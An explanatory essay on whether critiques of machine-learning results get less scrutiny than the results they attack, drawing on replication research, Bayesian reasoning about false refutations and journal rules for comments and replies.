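# Do critiques of AI results receive less scrutiny than the results they attack?

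## What it means for a critique to get less scrutiny

A *critique paper* is a paper, preprint or post whose main purpose is to show that a published AI result is wrong, overstated or unsupported. The disputed claim is the *attacked result*, and the people who published it are the *original authors*. *Scrutiny* means checking by people who didn't write the work. It can happen before publication, when reviewers read a manuscript, or afterwards, when readers write replies, re-run code or repeat experiments. Whether critique papers get less scrutiny than the results they attack bears on how well a research field corrects itself.

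Errors in both directions do harm. A *false refutation*, a critique that rejects a sound result, can end a worthwhile line of work. In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) argue that replacing false findings with false refutations is a bad trade for psychology, because a false refutation undoes progress the field has already made. They acknowledge that they were defending a finding of their own. A false result that stays unrefuted wastes effort. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that machine-learning conferences should open a track for refutations, cite a 2021 study of deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by trial and error. That study re-examined more than 16 prominent publications, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms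 were not the improvements their inventors had claimed.

### How peer review works in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences. At NeurIPS, one of the biggest, authors submit anonymized papers by a fixed deadline. Several anonymous reviewers score each paper and comment on it, and the authors reply in writing. An area chair, a researcher in charge of a batch of submissions, then decides with a senior colleague whether to accept the paper. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290. In its fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,921 technical reviewers, about one per submission. Each paper needs several reviews, so the typical reviewer has several papers to read.

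This review process does not require anyone to repeat the work. Under the current NeurIPS handbook (2026), reviewers need not read supplementary material, where authors put code and data. Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, and the form defines a rating of 3 or lower as meaning that they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. The attacked result may therefore have been checked only lightly, in which case a critique that received less scrutiny was hardly checked at all.

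Journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) take submissions year-round, outside the conference cycle (NeurIPS, 2026). TMLR also certifies reproducibility studies, so it is an obvious place to submit some critiques. Researchers can also post a manuscript publicly, as a preprint, before any reviewer has seen it. Some well-known critiques have appeared only as preprints, blog posts or threads on social media.

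### Four kinds of critique

How much checking a critique needs depends on what the critic offers as evidence.

A *checkable counterexample* is a single case that contradicts a general claim and that a reader can verify without trusting the critic. In "best-of-n" sampling, for example, a system draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. In an influential 2020 paper, OpenAI researchers presented log n − (n − 1)/n as an exact formula for the KL divergence, a measure of how far this selection moves the distribution of answers from the original. As Schaeffer and colleagues recount, later work showed that the formula is only an upper bound. It is not exact for a model that always gives the same answer. Choosing the best of four identical answers changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero, but a reader with a calculator can confirm that the formula gives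 log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64.

An error in a proof is nearly as easy to confirm, but it doesn't show that the theorem is false, as a counterexample would. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, recall that the paper introducing Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, contained a convergence theorem whose proof later turned out to be incorrect.

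In a *re-analysis*, the critic reuses the original paper's data or code. For instance, Schaeffer and several co-authors ran further experiments with the code of a paper that the ICLR conference had picked for a talk in 2025, and concluded that the evidence did not support its central claim. Readers can repeat such an analysis if the code is public, but they still have to judge whether the critic chose the right runs and the right comparison.

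A *failed replication* is a new attempt at an earlier study that does not find the reported result. Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, and one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Failed replications are the hardest critiques to check from outside, because the replicator's own choices of settings, samples and tests can produce a failure even when the original result is true. These choices are called *replicator degrees of freedom*. Bryan and colleagues give an example from research on charitable giving. The original experimenters posted letters asking for donations, with different wordings for different groups, and 11.8% of recipients gave money. The replicators sent a mass email instead, and fewer than 0.002% gave. So few people donated that the second experiment could hardly show which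 wording worked better. A machine-learning replicator who tunes the attacked method badly would have the same problem, and it would probably be harder to notice.

The remaining kind is the *conceptual argument*, which targets a definition, an assumption or an interpretation. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini made one against InstaHide, an algorithm meant to protect private data. He objected that its inventors called it private without ever defining the word, so no attack could count as breaking it. A reviewer of such an objection has nothing to re-run and can only assess the reasoning.

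Real critiques often mix these kinds. The "model collapse" papers predicted that generative models would degrade as they learned from the output of earlier models. Critics first argued that the predictions rested on an unrealistic assumption, that each new model sees only its predecessor's output. They then ran experiments on a mixture of real and synthetic data and found little or no degradation. The argument and the experiments need separate checks.

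### Three comparisons inside one claim

"Critiques get less scrutiny" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

Less scrutiny can mean that reviewers check a critique less carefully than they would check a paper like the one it attacks. One could test this directly by planting the same statistical error in a critique and in an ordinary submission, then counting how many reviewers of each notice it. Acceptance rates are a poor measure of scrutiny because reviewers reject papers for being dull as well as for being wrong.

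It can also mean that a critique on a blog or a preprint server has had less checking than the peer-reviewed paper it attacks. If only review before publication counts, this is true almost by definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues grant that critiques on blogs and social media escape the scrutiny of independent experts. In climate science, the bloggers at RealClimate likewise object that people who attack papers on other blogs seldom ask whether an alleged mistake changes the main result. But the difference is partly due to where the work appears, since a new positive result on a blog has had no reviewers either. After publication, a critique may even get more checking than the paper it attacks, because the original authors have a strong motive to read a public attack line by line.

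Finally, the claim can be about how far readers believe a critique, compared with the result it attacks, before anyone has checked either. The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in *Replication crisis crisis* (2016) that an original study has no special standing over its replication, since it differs only in having come first. He expected readers to lean towards whichever study they saw first, so he proposed a "time-reversal heuristic", in which they imagine that the large, preregistered replication came first and the original study second.

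In *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?*, Ernst, Hoekstra and colleagues (2018), including Gelman, tested that expectation. They showed 298 psychology researchers two invented studies of a treatment for panic attacks. One had 40 participants and found a benefit; the other had 200 and found none. About half of the researchers read the small positive study first, and the rest read the large null study first. Everyone then rated, on a nine-point scale, how strongly they believed the treatment worked. Those who read the positive study first ended with weaker belief in the treatment, by roughly one standard deviation (95% interval 0.82 to 1.32), whereas their belief should have been stronger if first impressions dominated. A sample of 365 students showed the same pattern.

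The positive study changed the researchers' beliefs by about the same amount whether they saw it first or second, but the null study changed them more when it came second, as a failed replication. So these readers gave extra weight to a failure to replicate, not just to the latest result. That fits the worry that people believe refutations too readily but doesn't establish it, because the null study was five times the size of the other and deserved more weight, and the experiment doesn't show which group ended up closer to the right level of belief. Ernst and colleagues also stress that they measured only superficial trust (one participant remarked that researchers normally spend more than 90 seconds on results), and they suspect that psychology's recent failed replications had made their participants wary. Machine-learning researchers have a different history and might respond differently.

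The three comparisons can give different answers, as an invented case shows. Suppose a team publishes a method that reduces the errors of image classifiers on ten datasets. Three reviewers approve the paper, but none of them runs the code. For a year, other groups treat the method with caution. Then a student tries it on two of the datasets, sees no gain, and posts a four-page preprint that no one has reviewed. Readers abandon the method within a week, so they have believed the critique faster than they ever believed the result. The student then submits the preprint to a conference, where a sceptical reviewer demands all ten datasets, re-runs the code, and discovers that the student left an important setting at its default value. In review, the critique has received more scrutiny than the original paper did. An observer could therefore correctly report that the critique got less scrutiny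 or more, depending on whether they looked only at the preprint or only at the conference reviews.

### Less scrutiny and too little scrutiny

Even solid evidence that critiques get less checking would not show that they get too little. The best-of-n counterexample needs one careful reader, and twenty more would add almost nothing. A failed replication that took a month of computing may need another month of computing from somebody else. A critique has had too little scrutiny when another check would have a fair chance of catching an error that matters, and would be worth the effort. This can be true even of a critique that got more checking than the result it attacks, and it need not be true of one that got much less.

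Some editors defend a lower bar for critiques. The editor of the *Critical Finance Review*, a finance journal that specialises in them, tells original authors that a critic need not overturn their finding with 95% certainty and that "50% is typically enough." He starts from the default hypothesis that nothing really works. A published paper had to clear a high bar to reject that default, but in his view its finding does not then become a new default that critics must reject with equal certainty.

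This argument concerns the standard of proof, meaning how much evidence suffices, not the amount of checking. The CFR holds critiques to a lower standard of proof but checks them more. Critiques take longer to get through its editorial process than ordinary submissions, critics must normally post their data and programs, and the original authors may write to the referees. The argument also suits only attacks on a claimed effect. Some attacked results in AI are negative, such as a claim that a class of models cannot do something, and a critic who says the models can do it is arguing against the default.

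### Reasons to expect an easier passage, or a harder one

People who suspect that critiques get less scrutiny usually give four reasons. Reviewers may already doubt the attacked result, perhaps because they once failed to make it work, and so read the critique as confirmation. A counterexample takes little effort to produce or read, and reviewers may give the same quick treatment to a critique that only resembles one, such as a single disappointing benchmark run. The researchers who produced the attacked result know it best, but they often have no part in reviewing the critique. Finally, nobody replicates the critique after it is published.

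Researchers' comments on incentives lend that last reason some support. Bryan and colleagues observe that in psychology a failure to replicate an important finding can reach a top journal, while successful replications attract much less attention, so a team that repeated the work and confirmed the finding could expect little credit. In machine learning, the organisers of a long-running reproducibility challenge write in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) that the field usually judges merit by novelty, which makes it hard for reproducibility studies of any kind to earn recognition.

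Other researchers claim the opposite, that critiques have a harder time than ordinary papers. Schaeffer and colleagues write that critical work is "oftentimes harder" to get through peer review, mostly because reviewers don't care about the prior work and so see little point in correcting it. Less often, they say, a reviewer opposes a critique because of ties to the work it attacks. They mention one critic who chose TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies but still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers. Outside machine learning, *while critique is certainly an important part of improving scientific fields* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces a letter in which a journal declined a critique of methods in several of its own papers. The editors called the criticisms important and offered to forward them to the authors concerned, but did not want to encourage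 articles that only criticise other people's methods.

The two claims are compatible, because a reviewer can reject a critique they find uninteresting, or accept one they welcome, without checking any of its numbers. How hard critiques are to publish is therefore weak evidence of how much scrutiny they get. There is little other evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues say that peer-reviewed evidence on post-publication critiques is scarce, and that some of their own observations rest on community anecdotes and personal experience. Several of them have written refutations, so they know the obstacles first-hand but also have a stake in the complaint.

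## Theory: how much checking a critique needs

The usual argument for checking critiques lightly comes from logic. One exception disproves a universal claim, so a critic needs to establish only a single case, while a defender has to account for all of them. Mathematicians accept this difference, and a referee may spend weeks checking a proof but only a few minutes checking a counterexample.

Whether the argument applies depends on the form of the attacked result. One counterexample can refute a claim that every case has some property, but no single example can refute a claim that some case has it. Many AI results only claim that something works in some case. A paper that reports a new training method beating an older one on a benchmark has shown that at least one configuration of the method did so. A critic who tries a different configuration and sees no gain hasn't contradicted the paper.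 To refute it outright, the critic would have to show that no reasonable configuration works, or that something was wrong with the reported run. Claims about what models cannot do are easier to refute. If a paper argues that no language model can multiply ten-digit numbers, one model that does it reliably is enough to refute the claim.

A claim that a method reduces errors on average across many datasets can be true even if the method fails on one of them. To refute it, a critic needs enough datasets to change the average, and each one is another chance to make a mistake.

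Even a sound counterexample can be disputed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos built his book *Proofs and Refutations* around Euler's formula for polyhedra, which states that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A defender can still reply that a hollow cube isn't a polyhedron, a manoeuvre that Lakatos called "monster-barring". A defender could object in the same way to the best-of-n counterexample, a language model that always gives the same answer, since nobody would deploy such a model. A reader judging a counterexample therefore has to check the original wording of the claim as well as the critic's arithmetic, which is still very little work.

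### What a failed test tests

Experiments are different because, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century, no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. The prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the materials and the conditions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is false but not which one. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to the whole body of a person's beliefs, and argued that someone can hold on to any statement by changing enough of their other beliefs.

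When a critic re-implements a machine-learning method and it fails, the critique depends on many assumptions: that the new code does what the paper described, that the settings suit the method, that the dataset is the same version, that the software's defaults haven't changed, that the random seeds weren't unlucky, and that the paper claimed what the critic thinks it claimed. The code for one attack on an image-classifier defence contained a bug. Even a critic who is 98% sure of each of ten independent assumptions should be only about 82% sure that all ten hold.

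Successful replications have the same weakness, because two teams that run the same faulty code will agree with each other. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) warns that both successful and failed replications can be hard to interpret.

Original authors can also use Duhem's point to explain away any critique. Lakatos imagined an astronomer who believes in Newton's physics and sees a planet stray from its predicted path. The astronomer proposes an unseen second planet. When telescopes find nothing, he proposes a cloud of dust that hides it, and he keeps adding assumptions rather than blame Newton. Lakatos thought such moves were sometimes acceptable, and judged each new assumption by whether it predicted something that people could then confirm. By that standard, original authors say little if they only blame a failed replication on the critic's learning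 rate, but they answer the critique if they name the right one and the method then works for somebody else.

### How much a reader must take on trust

Duhem's argument gives a way to rank the four kinds of critique by how many assumptions the critic has tested without showing the reader the tests. The more there are, the more the reader takes on trust.

A checkable counterexample requires almost no trust. A conceptual argument requires the next least, because readers can see all of it, though they may disagree about it for years. For example, readers can decide whether to accept Carlini's objection to InstaHide without having to believe him about anything he did in private.

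A re-analysis needs more checking. Because the two sides share data or code, many of the assumptions in the bundle can't explain their disagreement, but selective reporting still could. The critic may have tried thirty comparisons and reported the three that looked bad. Public code lets a reader confirm those three but doesn't show the other twenty-seven.

A failed replication needs the most checking, because only the critic has handled every assumption. A critique that combines several kinds of criticism needs as much checking as its weakest necessary step. For example, if a paper combines a clean argument with a decisive but badly described experiment, it needs as much checking as the experiment does.

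### The chance that a refutation is right

A short calculation shows how much these differences matter. Let f be the share of attacked results that are false. Let s be the chance that a critic who examines a false result refutes it, and a the chance that a critic who examines a true result "refutes" it anyway. The chance that a given refutation is right is then

fs / (fs + (1 − f)a).

Suppose that f is 0.3, s is 0.8 and a is 0.1. These values are illustrative, not measured. Out of 1,000 attacked results, 300 are false, and critics correctly refute 240 of them (80%). The other 700 are true, and critics wrongly refute 70 of them (10%). So 240 of the 310 refutations, or 77%, are right. If only a tenth of the attacked results are false, the same critics have fewer false results to find. They produce 80 right refutations and 90 wrong ones, so just 47% of their refutations are right.

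For a checkable counterexample, a is close to zero, because a critic can hardly produce a valid exception to a true universal claim. If a is 0.001, a refutation is right more than 98% of the time whether f is 0.3 or 0.1. The logical argument therefore justifies light checking when a is tiny, but not for a critique that merely resembles a counterexample.

If a reviewer has good reason to doubt the attacked result, f is higher and the critique's conclusion is more likely to be true, but a is no lower. A reviewer who skips the checks because the conclusion seems plausible may therefore approve a critique whose evidence is worthless. Readers who share the doubt will then treat that evidence as a second, independent reason to doubt the result.

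Nobody knows f for machine learning, and critics don't pick their targets at random. Bryan and colleagues suspect that replicators choose effects they already believe to be false, which would raise f if they are usually right. *Replication is a matter of impact*, a study of economics journals, found that replicators favour influential articles and articles from leading institutions. That pattern could raise or lower f, because influential articles aren't necessarily correct.

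The number of critics also matters. Suppose that five critics independently examine each result, and that any refutation is published. At least one critic will refute a false result almost every time (1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%), but at least one will also wrongly refute a true result 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The chance that a published refutation is right falls from 77% with one critic to about 51% with five.

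Review, by contrast, raises the share of critiques that are right. If it stopped half of the wrong critiques and mistakenly stopped a tenth of the right ones, that share would rise from 77% to about 86%.

| Situation, per 1,000 attacked results | False results refuted | True results "refuted" | Share of refuted results that are really false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, f = 0.3 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
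| One critic, f = 0.1 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Five critics, f = 0.3 | 300 | 287 | 51% |
| One critic with review, f = 0.3 | 216 | 35 | 86% |
| Five critics with review, f = 0.3 | 299 | 158 | 65% |

With one critic per result, reviewing critiques removes 35 wrong refutations but also loses 24 right ones. Someone who cares more about exposing false results than about protecting true ones might prefer not to review them. With five critics per result, review removes about 128 wrong refutations and loses fewer than one right one, because when reviewers mistakenly reject one sound critique, another usually passes. The case for reviewing critiques carefully is therefore strongest for famous results, which many people try to refute.

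This depends on the critics being independent. If all five use the same library with the same unsuitable default, they will fail together, so five critics are no better or worse than one.

It also matters whether unsuccessful attempts become public. Suppose five critics try to refute a result, one announces a refutation, and everyone learns that the other four found nothing wrong. With f at 0.3, the chance that the result is false is then under 1%. A reader who sees only that critique, and knows that up to five people tried, should put the chance at 51%.

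The economists Maniadis, Tufano and List use a calculation of the same form in *To Replicate or Not To Replicate?* to work out how likely a published finding is to be true after r successes in n attempts to replicate it. They assume that every attempt is published. In their model, a failed attempt is only slight evidence against a finding if the attempt was unlikely to detect a real effect. For example, a finding might start with an even chance of being true and then replicate in three of ten attempts. If each attempt had only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, the finding is about 95% likely to be true by their formula, because seven failures are about what one would expect even if the effect is real. If each attempt had a 70% chance, the finding is about 46% likely to be true.

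A single failed replication can be weak evidence against a finding. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) uses results from large replication projects in experimental economics, psychology and social science to estimate how often a finding that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05) would replicate with the same number of participants. In experimental economics, the best of the three fields, it would replicate only a quarter of the time. Before any replication, such a finding has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A failed replication raises that only to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%.

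By these figures, a in the formula is about 0.7, not 0.1. A replication of the same size fails about 71% of the time even when the effect isn't close to zero. This can happen without fraud or careless work, because many real effects are small and the original study reached significance partly through luck. A larger sample doesn't fully solve the problem if the replicator calculates the sample size from the original study's inflated estimate of the effect. Vu (2023) shows that replication rates then fall short of their target even when nobody manipulates the results and the original studies are well powered.

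The estimates suit their own fields better than they suit machine learning. A comparison of two classifiers on 10,000 test images has much less sampling noise than an experiment on 60 students, though results still vary by chance between training runs. Findings with stronger evidence also replicate more often, 40% of the time at p = 0.01. Vu and Faridani's model also leaves out differences in how the two teams ran their studies, where a critic has the most freedom.

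### Replicator degrees of freedom

The fullest study of that freedom is in psychology, by people with a stake in the answer. In 2011 Bryan and others reported that a small change of wording made Americans more likely to vote. Some people answered a short online survey about "being a voter" in the coming election, and others answered the same questions about "voting". Turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher in the "being a voter" group.

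The political scientist Alan Gerber and his coauthors tried to replicate this with more than 14 times as many people and found no effect. Bryan and colleagues objected to the setting. The original surveys went out just before a presidential election and a contested race for governor, whereas the replicators telephoned people before primary elections, nearly half of which had only one candidate. Bryan and colleagues argued that nobody takes pride in being a voter when there is nothing to decide. The replicators were unconvinced, but ran a second test with 3,078 people during four better-known elections and again reported no effect.

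Bryan and colleagues then re-analysed the data from that second test and questioned its design and analysis. The replicators had surveyed people from three days before the election until the polls closed, without screening out those who had already voted. In Houston, one of the four places, voters had cast 39% of all ballots before the study began. The replicators' model also contained 120 control variables, many of them nearly duplicates of one another. The software had to discard 25 of them, and the resulting estimate depended heavily on about 7% of the participants.

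To show that they weren't simply picking a friendlier analysis, Bryan and colleagues ran every analysis that a reasonable researcher might choose and reported all of them, a method called a *specification curve*. Of the 270 analyses, 137 found a statistically significant benefit, and the median estimate was 3.6 percentage points. They then repeated the process on 10,000 copies of the data, each shuffled so that any link between wording and turnout was pure chance. Only 3.1% of the copies produced as many significant results. When they added 930 analyses based on the replicators' choices, 42% of the total were still significant and the median was 2.9 points. The analyses with the replicators' exact control variables gave much lower estimates than any others.

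The shuffling estimates how often chance alone would produce such a favourable curve, not how often replicators wrongly refute true findings, so it gives no value for a.

The re-analysis also involves choices. Bryan and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Their simplest test, on people surveyed the day before the election, gave p = 0.036, and the more common two-sided test would have given about 0.07. Their most striking figure, 216 significant results out of 218, covers only people surveyed one or two days before the election. They chose those days after an algorithm had found the effect there in the same data.

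Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) reported the critics' third test in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*. After publicly committing to a design and an analysis, they surveyed 2,219 registered voters on the day before the 2016 presidential election. Turnout was 75.9% among those who read about being a voter and 78.5% among those who read about voting. The difference of −2.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so a conventional 95% interval runs from about −6.5 to +1.3. That rules out the original effect of 11 to 14 points and the smaller estimates from the re-analysis. The results leave a little room for Bryan and colleagues' argument about context, because the difference in the three most competitive states was +0.8 points with a standard error of 2.9, which is compatible with a gain of 4 points or with none.

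The dispute shows that reasonable-looking choices can reverse a verdict, but it is a poor example of a false refutation because the refuted finding may well have been false. It is also a single case. Maniadis and colleagues offer some broader evidence from replications of experiments in 150 economics journals. Among 84 of these replications, the odds of a more favourable outcome were about 3.9 times as high when the replicators had followed the original procedure exactly, as one would expect if departures from the design cause some failures. The estimate is imprecise, however, and when the economists re-coded a sample of the replications themselves, they agreed with their assistants' coding only about 70% of the time. Replicators may also follow the procedure more faithfully when they expect it to work.

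### The under-tuned method

How much to tune a method is the choice most likely to mislead in machine learning. Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings that someone has to pick by trial and error. A method's inventors usually try more settings than a critic does.

Suppose that random settings give a new method an accuracy anywhere between 70% and 80%, with every value equally likely. The best of k tries then averages 70 + 10k/(k + 1) per cent. The original authors try 99 settings and get about 79.9%. A critic tries four and gets about 78%. If an older method scores 79%, the authors honestly report that the new method beats it, and the critic honestly reports that it doesn't.

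The critic may not be the one at fault. If the original paper also gave the older method only four tries, that method's 79% is probably too low, and the paper's own comparison was unfair. Many good critiques show this kind of flaw. The arithmetic shows only that a comparison means little until the reader knows how much effort each method received.

Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, express this uncertainty as a "hacking interval", the range of answers that honest researchers could reach by making different but reasonable choices. To find it, one lists the permitted settings and adjustments to the data, fits the best model for each combination, and computes the quantity of interest. The smallest and largest values are the ends of the interval. In the example above, if any number of tries from 4 to 99 counts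 as reasonable, the new method's expected advantage runs from −1 to +0.9 points. Since the interval includes zero, neither the paper nor the critique has settled which method is better. If the whole interval were below zero, extra tuning within the agreed limits couldn't give the new method an expected advantage.

Coker and colleagues wrote about data analysis in general and didn't study failed replications. Their approach is also hard to apply to large models, because each extra setting can require another expensive training run. The two sides can still disagree about which settings are reasonable.

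Reproducing the original number first is simpler and takes less work. A critic who gets 79.9% with the original settings has shown that the code, the data and the software are probably fine. If the older method then reaches 80.5% with the same number of tries, the critique is strong, because little else in Duhem's bundle could explain the result. A critic who never got the method to work has shown much less. A reviewer can assess this in a few minutes, without running anything, by checking whether the number was reproduced and how much each method was tuned.

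### What a critic gains by checking

Whether critics take such precautions depends partly on what they gain by doing so. Maniadis and colleagues model three kinds of replicator. Unbiased replicators report whatever the data show, sympathetic ones turn some failures into successes, and adversarial ones turn some successes into failures. In their main illustration, a replication finds an effect 70% of the time when the effect is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, and an adversarial replicator misreports 40% of successes.

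When a finding with an even chance of being true fails one replication, it becomes about 76% likely to be false if the replicator was unbiased. If the replicator was adversarial, the figure is about 63%, because this replicator would often have reported a failure anyway. A success reported by an adversarial replicator is still as strong as evidence as one reported by an unbiased replicator, and the same reasoning applies to a failure reported by a friend of the original authors. Even readers who don't know the exact numbers can check a refutation more when the critic wanted it and less when the critic had hoped for the opposite.

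Maniadis and colleagues conclude that replication helps a field find the truth even when the replicators are biased. This conclusion assumes several independent attempts, all of them published, but much of the worry about critiques concerns a single attempt that nobody repeats.

Their model also takes the bias as given and doesn't explain where it comes from. A rough sketch can fill that gap. Suppose that a critic has just seen a method fail. Publishing the failure is worth B to the critic's career, and publishing a confirmation would be worth a smaller amount, b. One more round of tuning costs t. There is a chance q that the failure is the critic's own mistake, which the extra round would reveal. If the critic skips the extra round and publishes a mistake, there is a chance d that somebody exposes it, at a cost L to the critic's reputation. For a critic who cares only about career, the extra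 round pays when

dL > (B − b) + t/q.

If nobody re-tests critiques, d is zero and the condition can never hold. The critic gains more from a failure than from a confirmation, and further checking can only put the failure at risk. With B at 10, b at 2, t at 1 and q at 0.2, the right-hand side is 13. If the penalty for public exposure is 20, the chance of exposure has to be above 65% before the extra round is worthwhile. These numbers are invented too, and real critics also care about being right. But the sketch shows why the lack of later replications might affect the quality of critiques from the start. The same inequality applies to researchers who have just seen their own method succeed, though d may differ between the two groups. Among critics, d is probably higher for those whose targets are still active and annoyed than for those who criticize abandoned work.

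The sketch assumes that a refutation is rewarded more than a confirmation (B > b), and the evidence on whether this biases results is divided. *Incentives for Replication in Economics*, by Galiani, Gertler and Romero, examined attempts to reproduce published economics results from the original data and code, and reported "substantial evidence" of what it calls overturn bias. Ulrich Schimmack reached the opposite view about psychology in a 2025 review of the paper by Bryan and colleagues. He pointed out that such bias would be statistically detectable. If a set of replications had a 50% chance of detecting real effects and only 20% succeeded, someone must have been selecting failures. He wrote that such tests routinely find that original studies were selected for success, but that no one has yet shown that replications were selected for failure.

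Schimmack's test is a good one, and a claim that replicators seek out failures ought to pass it. His conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because he reports only an absence of evidence. The test would also miss some of the choices that Bryan and colleagues complained about. For example, a telephone survey before an uncontested election can produce an honest failure without any selection of results. Both accounts may be right, since an economist looking for errors in someone's code has a different task from a psychologist running a new experiment.

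### The cost of refuting a claim

A popular counterargument is that critics already do more than their share of the work. In 2013 the software developer Alberto Brandolini quipped that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. If he was right, extra demands on critics would protect bad results, because attacking them would take too much work.

Nobody derived the factor of ten from data, and it can't be true of every claim, since finding a counterexample to a theorem may take much less work than proving the theorem did. The quip fits claims that something works in some case, where the original authors needed one good run and the critic has to rule out many. In the under-tuned example, which has this form, four tries were enough to produce a doubtful refutation, and a convincing one might have needed 99 tries for each method.

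Refutations and replications are rare in economics. Wagner, Mueller-Langer and colleagues (2017), in *The Economics of Replication*, found that they made up less than 0.1% of publications in the top 50 journals between 1974 and 2014. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Do Economists Replicate?*, also found few "policing replications", which set out to check other people's work. The effort and expense of replicating are one possible explanation, but if they were the main one, replications should become more common when original authors share their data and code. *Replication is a matter of impact* reports no sign that they do. The shortage seems to have more to do with weak rewards for replicating, and Ankel-Peters and colleagues call for stronger incentives. Machine learning could differ, since running someone's code there can be either trivial or prohibitively expensive.

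The effort that goes into a critique is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. A counterexample that took months to find may take a minute to verify, while the errors in a careless replication that took an afternoon to run may take a month to expose. A reviewer who assumes that critiques made with little effort are simple, and so reads them quickly, will miss those errors, even though the assumption holds for a counterexample that someone found by luck.

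## Venue rules: who has to check a critique before publication

Reviewers can catch errors only in the critiques they receive, and many venues don't require anyone to send them critiques. A venue's written rules show who must read a critique before it appears and whether the original authors hear about it before everyone else, but not how carefully anyone reads it. Required reviews may be careless, and an editor who is free to skip review may still spend a week with the critic's data.

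### Letters, comments and replies in journals

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, compared the formats that journals offer for critiques, such as letters and comments. In the winter of 2019–20 they collected the author guidelines of 330 journals, the 15 with the highest impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) in each of 22 disciplines. Of these, 207 (63%) accepted critiques, including all 15 in clinical medicine but only two in mathematics. Some journals offered more than one format, which brought the total to 250.

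| Format | Number | Median word limit | Median deadline after publication | Guidelines mention outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 118 | 500 | 8 weeks | 20% |
| Commentaries | 85 | 1,200 | 26 weeks | 55% |
| Web comments | 41 | 600 | no fixed deadlines | 0% |
| All formats, including six others | 250 | 1,000 | 12 weeks | 30% |

The medians cover only formats with a numerical limit. About two thirds had a word limit and a fifth had a deadline.

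"Outside reviewers" here means people who are neither editors of the journal nor the original authors. The 30% includes formats where the editor decides case by case whether to consult them. Some journals may also review critiques without announcing it, so the true share could be higher. Still, leading journals normally send research articles to outside reviewers, so the written rules require less checking for a typical letter than for the article it criticizes.

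Limits on length and timing also affect what a critic can show. The *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of 175 words, within three weeks of publication. That is enough for a short conceptual argument or a simple counterexample, but not for a proper description of a re-analysis, and few people could replicate a study in three weeks. *Science* offered a 1,000-word format, but critics had only three months to submit. Light review does little harm when a format holds only points that are easy to check, but it is riskier when a critic fits a re-analysis into 300 words, because readers have to trust the details left out.

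The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science openly publishes short critiques without peer review. Its editors alone decide which of these letters to publish, and they invite counterexamples, objections and corrections of fact. The original authors may respond, and then the exchange ends. Skipping peer review seems reasonable for a counterexample.

The Ecological Society of America has stricter rules. Under its *Submission and Review Guidelines for Comments & Replies* (2022), an editor who doesn't decide on a critique immediately generally seeks two reviews. The journal also invites the attacked paper's corresponding author to review the critique. This review can't replace the other two, and the critic can read it. Original authors who want to publish a reply must sign their review. If the editor accepts the critique, the original authors receive the final version and have four weeks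 to write a reply, which is published alongside it. The editor may accept a short, simple reply without any review, even if the critique had three reviewers.

The biology journal *eLife* required critics to contact the original authors but made outside review optional. Rodgers described the procedure in *Introducing Scientific Correspondence at eLife*, when the journal published its first critiques in this format. Critics had to contact the original authors before submitting and supply evidence of this, ideally the emails. The critique had to reach the journal within a year of the original paper. If the editors judged it a credible challenge to the paper's central findings, they gave the original authors 14 days to respond. The editors then decided whether to consult reviewers, and they could publish both the challenge and the response without doing so.

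Rodgers added that *Nature* set no deadline for critiques but published relatively few. *Nature* now calls the format Matters Arising, as do other journals from its publisher. According to BMC Agriculture's *Matters Arising* page, that journal may publish critiques after peer review, usually with a reply from the original authors. Critics are supposed to rely on what researchers knew when the original paper appeared, so it is hard to use the format for an objection based on newer work. BioMed Central, which publishes the journal, also strongly encourages critics to contact the original authors first, because that often settles the matter.

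At *eLife* and the ecology journals, the editor who handled the criticized paper usually handles the critique as well. That editor knows the paper but also accepted it, and may be reluctant to admit that this was a mistake. Hardwicke and colleagues suggest that journals appoint an independent editor for critiques and publish how many they receive, reject and print. These figures would help show whether editors use their discretion to check critiques lightly or to keep them out.

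### Four routes in machine learning

A critic in machine learning can submit to a conference's main track, comment publicly on a paper at ICLR, submit to TMLR or post a preprint. Different people check the work on each route.

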